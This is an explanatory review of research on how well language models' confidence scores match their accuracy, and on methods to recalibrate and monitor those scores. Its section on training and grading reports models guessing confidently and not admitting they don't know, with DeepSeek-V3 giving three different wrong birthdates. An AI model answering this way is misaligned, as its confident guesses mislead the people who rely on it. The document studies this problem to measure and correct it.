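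The comparison with base models was not entirely fair, because the main results use one prompt for every model. With that prompt, instruction-tuned models put an average of 99% of their probability on the four letters, while base models put 24% there. A plainer prompt raised the base models' average to 59% but lowered the instruction-tuned models' to 36%. Müller and colleagues rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one, which removes the most obvious distortion. But a base model that only partly follows the task may still spread its probability across the letters for reasons that have little to do with the question's difficulty.

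Reasoning affected model families differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were as polarized as the instruction-tuned models and tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning. Qwen3 and two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 considered several options. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better.

These differences varied more by developer than by model size or design, so Müller and colleagues suspect the training recipe is the cause, but they can't test this because the recipes are not public. The Magistral result is less reliable than the others. The model almost never finished reasoning within 4,096 tokens, so the researchers cut its reasoning short and added an instruction to answer with a letter. Its probabilities might have been different if it had finished reasoning.

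Reasoning therefore does not reliably fix overconfidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn that reasoning models are prone to giving plausible but wrong answers with confidence.

### Why sampling agreement held up better

In the second experiment, 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote out full solutions, with average lengths ranging from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA. Each model answered 250 questions per data set, ten times each, for a total of 685,000 responses. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged separately whether each option was right. Müller and colleagues then applied four confidence methods to the same responses.

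Three of the methods failed. Verbalized confidence was nearly always one of a few high numbers, although gpt-oss did somewhat better on the hardest questions. For many models, the self-check gave scores close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong, as we would expect if post-training had pushed the probabilities of "true" and "false" toward 0 or 1. The third method multiplied the confidences of all the tokens, so long answers always scored close to zero. For example, a thousand-token answer with a confidence of 0.99 for each token would score about 0.00004.

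Only sampling agreement was well calibrated across model families and types of question. Müller and colleagues suggest this is because the other methods measure a single response, while agreement compares several. Suppose 60% of a model's lines of reasoning end in answer B and 40% end in C. Each may make its own conclusion look almost certain, so the final token has a probability of 0.99 every time. We see the disagreement only when we compare different lines of reasoning, which gives B an agreement of 0.6. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

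The evidence for good calibration is also weaker than it first appears. The main comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when calibration is poor. For example, if accuracy is 25%, 50% and 75% at confidences of 0%, 50% and 100%, the correlation is 1, but the model is overconfident by 25 points when its confidence is 100%.

Yes-or-no judgements also produce a rising curve almost automatically. If eight of ten responses reject an option and two accept it, the eight get a confidence of 0.8, the two get 0.2, and exactly one group is right. High scores therefore go with higher accuracy whenever the majority is right more than half the time. The arithmetic questions are better evidence because they don't have this property, and agreement tracked accuracy there too.

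Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were overconfident when confidence was measured by sampling agreement. To score agreement, they judged only the most common answer, while Müller and colleagues judged every response. Agreement is safer to use as the best first comparison than as a standard that other scores should match. It will still be wrong when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

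### Probabilities over the whole response

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, reached a more favourable conclusion about token probabilities. It found better signals in the probabilities of the whole reasoning trace than in those of individual tokens. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) appears to be a fuller version of the same study.

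They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics questions. One score averaged the probabilities of the final answer's tokens, and another averaged those of every token in the response. The whole-response average had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and data set. These are four of them:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
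|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

For Qwen3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer tokens equals the error rate, so their probability was practically 1 every time. This is unsurprising, because a model that has just written "48 + 24 = 72" only has to copy the 72 to give its final answer.

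The result is compatible with the failure of the token-based method that Müller and colleagues tested, because an average of token probabilities does not shrink with length the way their product does. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the average is still 0.99.

But part of the lower ECE may be luck. An average over every token is usually high because it includes a lot of routine wording, and high confidence happens to match the high accuracy on easy questions. Given Llama's accuracy and ECE on GSM8K, its average confidence there must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, it was about 0.81 if the scores were too high throughout. Accuracy fell by 47 points between the two sets, while confidence fell by no more than about seven.

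There is better evidence that the trace helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues found that the average token probability tended to rise over a response when the final answer was right and fall when it was wrong. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) predicted correctness from the pattern of uncertainty over the trace, with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on mathematics and logic problems, and reached 0.801 using only the first few hundred tokens. A tester who sees answer probabilities stuck near 1 should therefore check the rest of the response for a signal before concluding that the model has no information about whether its answer is right.

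Ma and colleagues also tried a method that requires open weights. They kept the response fixed, reran the model with some of its internal connections randomly switched off, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied. This method had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, ranging from 0.028 to 0.188. However, they tuned the share of disabled connections separately for each model and data set, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

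### How training and grading can reward a confident guess

A base model learns to predict text, and it gets the best training score when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this produces a basic form of calibration. One easy way to adjust a model is to scale the probabilities of all responses above a certain probability up or down together. If that would improve the training score, a well-trained base model should have made the change already, so the total probability it gives those responses should be close to their total frequency in the data.

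Rewarding only correct answers instead encourages a model to always give the most likely answer. Suppose A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A model that samples its answers in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time. Training with this reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 1, although A is still only 60% likely to be right. This could produce the polarization that Müller and colleagues observed, and enough training would also inflate sampling agreement.

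Kalai and colleagues describe a related incentive that discourages models from admitting that they don't know. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

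When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Any one of these answers would have looked like knowledge, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing.

The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

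p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6 and the model should abstain.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence scores. A benchmark that counts only right answers gives the same result whether the model reports 0.1 or 0.9 confidence in its guess. Inflated scores may come from another part of post-training, in which models learn from human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their choices score such answers higher.

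Later evidence suggests that the details of training matter. The differences between developers in the 2026 benchmark fit this view, as do the post-trained Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues found better calibrated than their base versions. But none of these studies isolates the effect of grading. Doing so would require comparing two copies of a model trained identically except for the reward for abstaining.

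### When a model forms its stated confidence

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might assess the answer earlier and retrieve the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. They showed the model a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

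The study concentrates on two tokens, the line break directly after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. A language model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a confidence rating, which comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant before the request.

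| Intervention | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Steering: add the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases to the activations, or subtract it | Confidence rose or fell. The effect peaked at layers 21–25 at the line break and 30–35 at the colon |
| Patching: replace the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, then restore the original activations at one token | Partial recovery from the line break, nearly complete recovery from the colon |
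| Averaging: replace the activations at one token with an average over many questions | Partial disruption at both tokens |
| Swapping: insert the activations from a question with a different confidence | Confidence moved towards that of the other question |

As a control, Kumaran and colleagues repeated these interventions at the token just after the line break, where they had essentially no effect. They also swapped activations between questions with the same confidence, to measure the disruption that any swap causes. Swaps between questions with different confidence produced a larger shift.

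They then blocked the connections through which one token draws on another, using a shorter prompt and a scale from 0 to 9. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than the control did. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The results suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon.

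But with the longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information reached the colon indirectly, through the hundred or so tokens in between. Most of the interventions gave similar results in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Magistral, a reasoning model, averaging out the line break had no effect, perhaps because the reasoning trace also carried information about confidence. The researchers therefore describe storage and retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the cases they studied, but not the only one.

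The stored signal contained more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six statistics computed from those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of the answer, but a richer evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, better than the 0.71 of the stated confidence, so some of the extra variance may reflect irrelevant features of the question or answer.

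A tester who words the request better may change how the model turns the stored signal into a number, but is less likely to improve the signal itself.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make its confidence too high. They used two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

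For each wrong answer, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given the correct one. They selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30). They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

The top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the network's total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Within each model, about eight of the ten most important components were the same for all three question sets, and these were mostly in the middle and later layers.

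Zhao and colleagues then steered these ten components while the model gave its rating, which left the answers unchanged. They calculated the steering direction as the average activation with the model's own wrong answer minus the average with the correct one, then subtracted a fraction of it from the components' activations.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE with best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
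| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by a similar amount, from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best steering strength using the same questions on which they report results.

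A low ECE also doesn't mean the ratings became more useful. When the steering strength for Llama on PopQA rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the ratings probably separated right from wrong less well. A simple curve fitted to labelled scores reached an ECE of 0.008 for this model and data set without access to the network. Zhao and colleagues present steering as evidence about the cause, not as a better method of recalibration.

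Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.50 on the scale of the model's raw output scores. Among the controls, a different wording of the correct answer lowered it by 8.24, a plausible wrong answer by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.68. The components therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own choice, and hardly at all to whether it is true.

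That conclusion may apply only to the selected cases, all of which were confident errors where inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the same analysis produced a completely different top ten components. The models do seem to have some ability to recognize a correct answer, but it involves other components.

This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' findings. An assessment of how well an answer fits the question could be fairly informative on average and still be high for a wrong answer the model would give again.

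All the interventions in these two studies require open weights, but a tester can substitute answers through any commercial interface. The tester takes a question the model got wrong and asks the model how confident it is in its own answer, in the correct answer and in another wrong one. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the model probably has a misconception, and a different prompt is unlikely to help. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 suggest that the model can recognize the correct answer, so showing it several candidates before asking may improve its confidence estimate. If all three scores are 0.9, the score is of little use for judging the answer, and agreement among sampled answers is a better measure to try.

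## Recalibrating scores and checking that the correction holds

A tester who can't remove the cause of a wrong confidence score can still correct the score. If a model's answers with confidence 0.9 are right 70% of the time, a program can replace 0.9 with 0.7 without changing the model or its answers. When a model states only a few different scores, a short table of replacements is enough. Token probabilities and probes produce too many different values for a table, so the tester fits a function, often called a map, from raw scores to corrected ones.

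### Four standard maps

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work with log-odds, z = log(c / (1 − c)), where c is the raw confidence. A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. The logistic function σ turns log-odds back into a confidence.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

new confidence = σ(z / T).

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. For a question with several options, the program raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples, which a program can find by trying a few dozen values.

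Platt scaling has a multiplier and a constant, and the tester fits both by minimizing log loss:

new confidence = σ(a × z + b).

The constant term in Platt scaling matters when scores are too high or too low throughout. For example, if a model gives every answer a score of 0.9, Platt scaling can lower that score to 0.3, while temperature scaling can't lower it below 0.5.

Histogram binning sorts the raw scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of the labelled answers in its bin.

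Isotonic regression finds the step function that never decreases and has the lowest squared error. The usual algorithm starts with a separate block for each distinct score. Whenever a block has higher accuracy than the block above it, the algorithm merges the two, and it continues until no such pair remains. In this example it merges 0.7 and 0.8:

| Raw score | Correct answers out of 10 | Corrected score |
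|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.90 |

The four maps can repair different errors:

| Map | Numbers to fit | Errors it can repair | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Scores that are all too extreme or all too cautious | Scores that are too high both above and below 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The same, plus a general shift up or down | Distortions that don't follow a logistic curve |
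| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | Any pattern across bins, even higher scores with lower accuracy | Differences within a bin |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Any distortion that keeps the scores in the right order | Scores in the wrong order |

More flexible recalibration methods need more labeled examples. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, states that isotonic regression performs as well as or better than Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 examples, but overfits more easily on small data sets.

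### What a map cannot add

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank correct answers against incorrect ones. Any strictly increasing map preserves that ranking, so AUROC stays the same. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier can therefore turn a badly calibrated score into a well-calibrated one, but it can't help a reviewer decide which answers to check first.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression can change AUROC because they give different scores the same value. A correct answer at 0.88 and an incorrect one at 0.82 might both become 0.85, and the pair then counts as half instead of one toward AUROC. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of two bins, which improves AUROC if the original order was wrong.

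Temperature scaling over several options can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because the result depends on all the probabilities and not just the highest. With T = 2, a top probability of 0.6 becomes 0.55 if there is one other option, but 0.27 if eleven other options share the rest equally. The order of options within each question stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

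In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of maps in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a model with a data set of tables or images. They judged each map by how much it lowered the Brier score on new data. A map that uses only the scores can't add information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from better calibration. Discarding information worsens the Brier score, but ECE doesn't measure that loss. This is why replacing every score with the average accuracy could look like the best correction in the image-classifier test described earlier.

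Smooth maps generally performed best. For outcomes with two values, such as right or wrong, Platt scaling on log-odds and two close relatives did best on average. Binning methods ranked well by ECE but often made the Brier score worse than no correction. Applying Platt scaling to the probabilities without converting them to log-odds also made results worse on one large set of experiments with older models. No map helped much on that set. The best one beat about 60% of its competitors, while leaving the scores alone beat about 50%.

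Berta and colleagues did not include language models. Their case against binning is probably weaker for verbalized confidence, because a bin can hold only answers with the same stated score, so grouping them loses no information.

### One temperature or one per group

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri show how a standard correction can make calibration worse. They used Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. Laya doesn't generate text, so their results may not apply to chat models.

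The 1,065 test items were synthetic. A Qwen model wrote each item to fit a chosen label, then labelled the item without seeing that label, and Khan and Misri dropped the items where the two labels differed. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with Qwen on items cleaner than real support tickets would be.

The items are grouped by question type and number of options. A positive gap means overconfidence. The last column gives the ECE after fitting a separate temperature to each group.

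| Group | Items | Gap | Best T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | −0.054 | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | +0.225 | 4.20 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Rating, 3–5 levels | 89 | +0.083 | 1.03 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −0.117 | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.068 |

The pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average of the four groups' ECEs was 0.143, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in the pool. The best single temperature was 2.43, a compromise between a group that needed 4.20 and one that needed 0.75. Applying it raised the pooled ECE to 0.173 and the group average to 0.210. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered the pooled ECE to 0.039 and the group average to 0.073.

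The single temperature improved log loss from 0.694 to 0.660. The group with the most options had many confident mistakes, which dominate log loss, so correcting that group outweighed the damage to the others. The Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.219, so a tester who checked it would have had reason not to use the map.

The group average overstates the benefit of separate temperatures, because it gives 25 yes-or-no items the same weight as 681 choice items. Almost a third of the improvement came from that small group, whose original error was within its noise floor. In the largest group, the ECE barely changed. Its gap ranged from −0.22 on Japanese items to +0.15 on Arabic ones, and one temperature can't correct both. (The local corrections and multicalibration methods described earlier are designed for such cases, but they need far more data.)

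Much of Laya's overconfidence came from its own configuration file, which set a temperature of 0.1006 for questions with 11 or more options. That temperature would make the probabilities extremely sharp. The software raised it to 0.5, but a temperature of about 2.1 fit the data best. Checking whether a system already applies a correction is worthwhile before fitting a new one.

Rounding in the logged scores can also distort the fit. Laya's probabilities were logged to four decimal places, and many options had a logged probability of exactly zero as a result. The best T for the group with the most options was 4.20, 2.84 or 2.25, depending on which small number replaced the zeros. The corrected ECE hardly changed, but storing the raw outputs avoids the problem.

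### How many labels each map needs

Khan and Misri limited the number of labelled items per group and measured the result on other items. They counted a map as effective once it brought the group average below 65% of its original value, or about 0.093 here.

| Map | Labels per group to reach that level | Group average with all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.046 |
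| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling reached 0.089 with 10 labels per group, the smallest number tested, and improved little with more. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling from 40 labels onward. But the four maps had similar Brier scores, from 0.169 to 0.173, so the choice between them mattered much less than using separate groups.

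These label counts are rough because the yes-or-no group had only 25 items, too few to supply 40 for fitting. They were enough to fit a useful map, but confirming that the map works can take hundreds of labels, as the sample sizes given earlier imply.

Small groups are a particular problem for isotonic regression. If the lowest or highest block contains only wrong or only right answers, the map returns exactly 0 or 1. This happened for every yes-or-no item and for 40% of the rating items. Software that treats a score of 1 as certainty would accept those answers without review. Khan and Misri suggest keeping the output between 0.02 and 0.98, or using temperature scaling instead.

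### Cross-fitting

Testing a recalibration map on the answers used to fit it overstates how well it works. Histogram binning sets each bin's score to that bin's accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on those answers is zero by construction. On items left out of the fitting, the group average ECE for Laya was 0.059.

Cross-fitting gives an honest estimate without setting labels aside permanently:

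1. Divide the labelled answers at random into five parts, keeping repeated answers to one question together.
2. Fit the map on four parts and use it to correct the scores in the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once.
4. Compute the ECE and Brier score from all the corrected scores.

Each answer then has a corrected score from a map fitted without that answer. The map to deploy is a new one fitted on all the answers, and the cross-fitted scores can be used to estimate how well it will perform. If the scores come from a probe, the map also needs to be fitted on answers the probe wasn't trained on. A probe performs better on its training answers than on new ones, so according to scikit-learn's documentation, fitting the map on the training answers leaves the corrected scores too close to 0 and 1.

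A single random split can give a misleading result. For isotonic regression, the group average was 0.108 with one split and 0.074 when averaged over ten. Repeating the procedure ten times takes almost no extra work because it reuses the same labels.

### Holding out a whole data set

Cross-fitting assumes that future questions will resemble the labelled ones. In Laya's case, each random part contained a mixture of the same seven data sets. As a stricter check, Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six sets and tested them on the seventh, then repeated this with each of the other sets held out in turn.

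The group average then fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 under random division. ECE fell on five sets but rose from 0.058 to 0.092 on the multilingual set and from 0.143 to 0.156 on a set of urgency ratings.

They also ran both checks on 33 checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Separate temperatures lowered the group average for 31 checkpoints when the data was split at random, but for only 21 when a whole set was held out. Thirty of the checkpoints came from one training recipe, so these counts are weaker evidence than counts from 33 unrelated models.

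The gap between 31 and 21 is a good reason to prefer the stricter check whenever labelled data come from several sources. Even that check was fairly lenient here, because the same Qwen model wrote all seven sets. For a product, holding out the most recent month of questions is closer to how the map will be used.

### Answering only above a threshold

Many systems answer a question when their confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. The share of questions the system answers is called coverage. Recalibration changes the confidence scores, so it can change both coverage and the error rate at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, Laya's coverage fell from 34.0% before correction to 29.0% afterwards, and its error rate fell from 16.0% to 5.8%.

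Khan and Misri then looked for the lowest threshold that would keep errors to 10% of the accepted answers. They divided the data randomly into five parts, chose the threshold on four and applied it to the fifth, and repeated this for ten random divisions.

| Rule | Coverage | Error among accepted answers | Divisions that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
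| One threshold, scores corrected by group | 46.3% | 10.5% | 0 of 10 |
| A threshold for each group, original scores | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4 of 10 |

With the original scores, many of the top-ranked answers were to questions with 11 or more options, and too many of those answers were wrong. A single threshold high enough to exclude most of them also excluded nearly all the other answers.

Recalibrating the scores raised coverage almost sevenfold, but setting a separate threshold for each group on the original scores did nearly as well. The two methods are almost the same, because a single threshold on the recalibrated scores corresponds to a different threshold for each group on the original ones. Most of the gain came from treating the groups separately, so a team that only needs to decide whether to accept or review each output could skip recalibration.

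When costs change, a system with calibrated scores can calculate its new threshold for accepting answers directly from those costs. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs r, accepting an answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should accept when p is above 1 − r. The threshold is 0.85 when a review costs 0.15, and it falls to 0.70 if that cost doubles. A threshold on uncalibrated scores would have to be refitted after each change.

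Neither of the better rules met the 10% target reliably. The lowest threshold that meets a target on one sample usually does so partly by luck, so the error rate tends to be higher on new data. A safer rule requires the sample's error rate to be below the target by a margin. For a threshold chosen in advance, 4 or fewer errors in 100 accepted answers would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 10%. The overall rate can also hide a higher error rate in one group. With one threshold on the corrected scores, 15% of the accepted answers were wrong in the group with the most options.

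A sound correction sometimes lowers every score below the threshold for answering, so the model always abstains. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) reports that recalibration had this effect on SimpleQA for all but one of the models. Abstaining reduced these models' average loss because they had been wrong too often for answering to be worthwhile.

### Moving a correction to a new kind of task

A team may want to fit a map on one task and reuse it on another that has no labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 language models used as judges. Each judge read a question, a candidate answer and a reference, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and trivia, with 40 items in each.

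They fitted maps on 24 items from one domain and tested them on 24 items from another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. For comparison, they also fitted maps on 16 labelled items from the new domain. These are the results for the main 448 transfers, which used eight small judges:

| Map | Data for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers that made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
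| Isotonic regression | Old domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | Old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All domains except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Recalibrating with 16 labels from the target domain worked better than reusing any map fitted on another domain. Each transfer had only 24 test items, so some individual results are due to chance, but the same method also did best when a different model wrote the candidate answers.

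Temperature scaling probably transfers better to new domains than Platt scaling because its worst case is milder. At worst, it moves an overconfident score to 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy. Platt scaling also fits a constant, which carries over the old domain's accuracy. If 90% of answers were right in the old domain, it may push most scores towards 0.9. In a new domain where only 30% are right, scoring every answer 0.9 would give a Brier score of 0.57.

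The large improvements in the table mostly reflect how bad the original scores were. Their average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from reporting 0.5 every time. The best correction lowered the average to 0.243, barely better than that baseline, so the correction removed false confidence without making the judges very informative.

Reusing Platt scaling fitted on another domain was riskier for better judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved it by the same amount. The Claude comparison covers only one model and 320 items.

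A calibration map fitted on other domains can also make a threshold that worked before reject many more answers. When the judges accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37%.

A map can fail to transfer even when accuracy is similar in both domains. Afrin and Shihab give a simple example. In the old domain, half the answers have confidence 0.25 and half have 0.75, and both scores are calibrated. In the new domain, answers with 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers with 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every score in the new one is off by 50 percentage points. In their data, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, and of 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Both correlations could be due to chance.

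They also derived a formal test for rejecting bad maps with a guaranteed error rate. With 1,024 labels per domain, it rejected only 13% of the bad maps. Anyone with even a few labels from the new domain would do better to use them to fit a temperature.

### Recalibrating without labels

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels or assumptions. The same questions, answers and scores could occur in two possible worlds, one where 25% of the answers are right and one where 75% are. A method without labels must give the same confidence in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. A label-free method therefore depends on an assumption about where good probabilities can be found.

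Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, assume that a base model is better calibrated than its post-trained version. This fits many but not all of the comparisons described earlier. Using a set of unlabelled multiple-choice questions, they choose the single temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

Questions on which the two models prefer different options cause difficulty. Temperature can't change the order of the options, so the only way to move probability towards the base model's choice is to flatten all the probabilities. Too many such questions push the temperature too high. An earlier method, DACA, leaves them out. SupportCal keeps them but gives each a weight:

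weight = u × (average u of several other base models),

where u is the probability a base model gives to the post-trained model's answer, divided by the probability it gives to its own favourite.

Suppose the post-trained model answers B, and its base version gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.40. Then u is 0.8. If the average u of the other base models is 0.7, the question's weight is 0.56. If the base version had given A 0.90 and B 0.05, the weight would be 0.04. Questions on which the two versions agree have a weight of 1. The chosen temperature minimizes the weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model's probabilities to the adjusted ones.

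| Questions | Models | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, DACA | ECE, SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 12 | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 7 | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement came from using the base model, which DACA also does. The weights removed another one or two percentage points of error. On MathQA, averaging the probabilities over different orders of the answer options worked better than SupportCal for three of the seven models.

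The method did much worse on classifying the sentiment of tweets, where the average ECE after correction was still 0.15. This is probably because the base models were poorly calibrated on that task, which someone without labels couldn't discover. Luo and colleagues don't compare SupportCal with the natural alternative, a temperature fitted on a few dozen labels. SupportCal needs the base model's probabilities and a fixed list of options, so it can't correct most commercial chat models or free-text answers.

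### Drift after release

A recalibration map can stop working when users ask different questions, when the provider updates the model, or when the right answers change. Most of the long-term evidence comes from models other than language models. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), models that estimate credit risk had an ECE of 0.071 to 0.081 on a later period. Refitting the map with labels from that period lowered the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. A simple map could therefore describe most of the error, but nobody would have had the labels in time to fit it.

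*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) followed a model over nine yearly periods. Regular recalibration lowered the average ECE but made it vary more from year to year. Acting only when a monitor detected drift required one retraining and two recalibrations, at about a quarter of the cost of continual retraining.

Changing only the format of the text can make a correction less effective. When Khan and Misri converted four of Laya's data sets to capital letters, accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the group average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram map fitted on the original text lowered the ECE to 0.169, which was 63% of the improvement from a map fitted on the capitalized text, which lowered it to 0.116.

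A new model version needs a new check even if it scores better on benchmarks. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy while making some previously correct answers wrong. No single signal, including the new model's confidence, predicted these errors for every type of task.

### Monitoring without constant false alarms

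Repeating an ordinary statistical test is a poor way to watch for drift. A team that every day runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a stable model.

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) monitors calibration with a running bet instead. The stake starts at 1, and each new outcome multiplies it by some factor. If calibration hasn't changed, the factor is at most 1 on average, whatever happened before. The chance that the stake reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Farran spreads the stake over all the dates on which a change could have begun.

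In simulations with numerical predictions, this method detected changes about as often as the best existing detectors. It was much slower when the change affected only some of the inputs. It also detects only changes, so it would never flag a model that was overconfident from the start.

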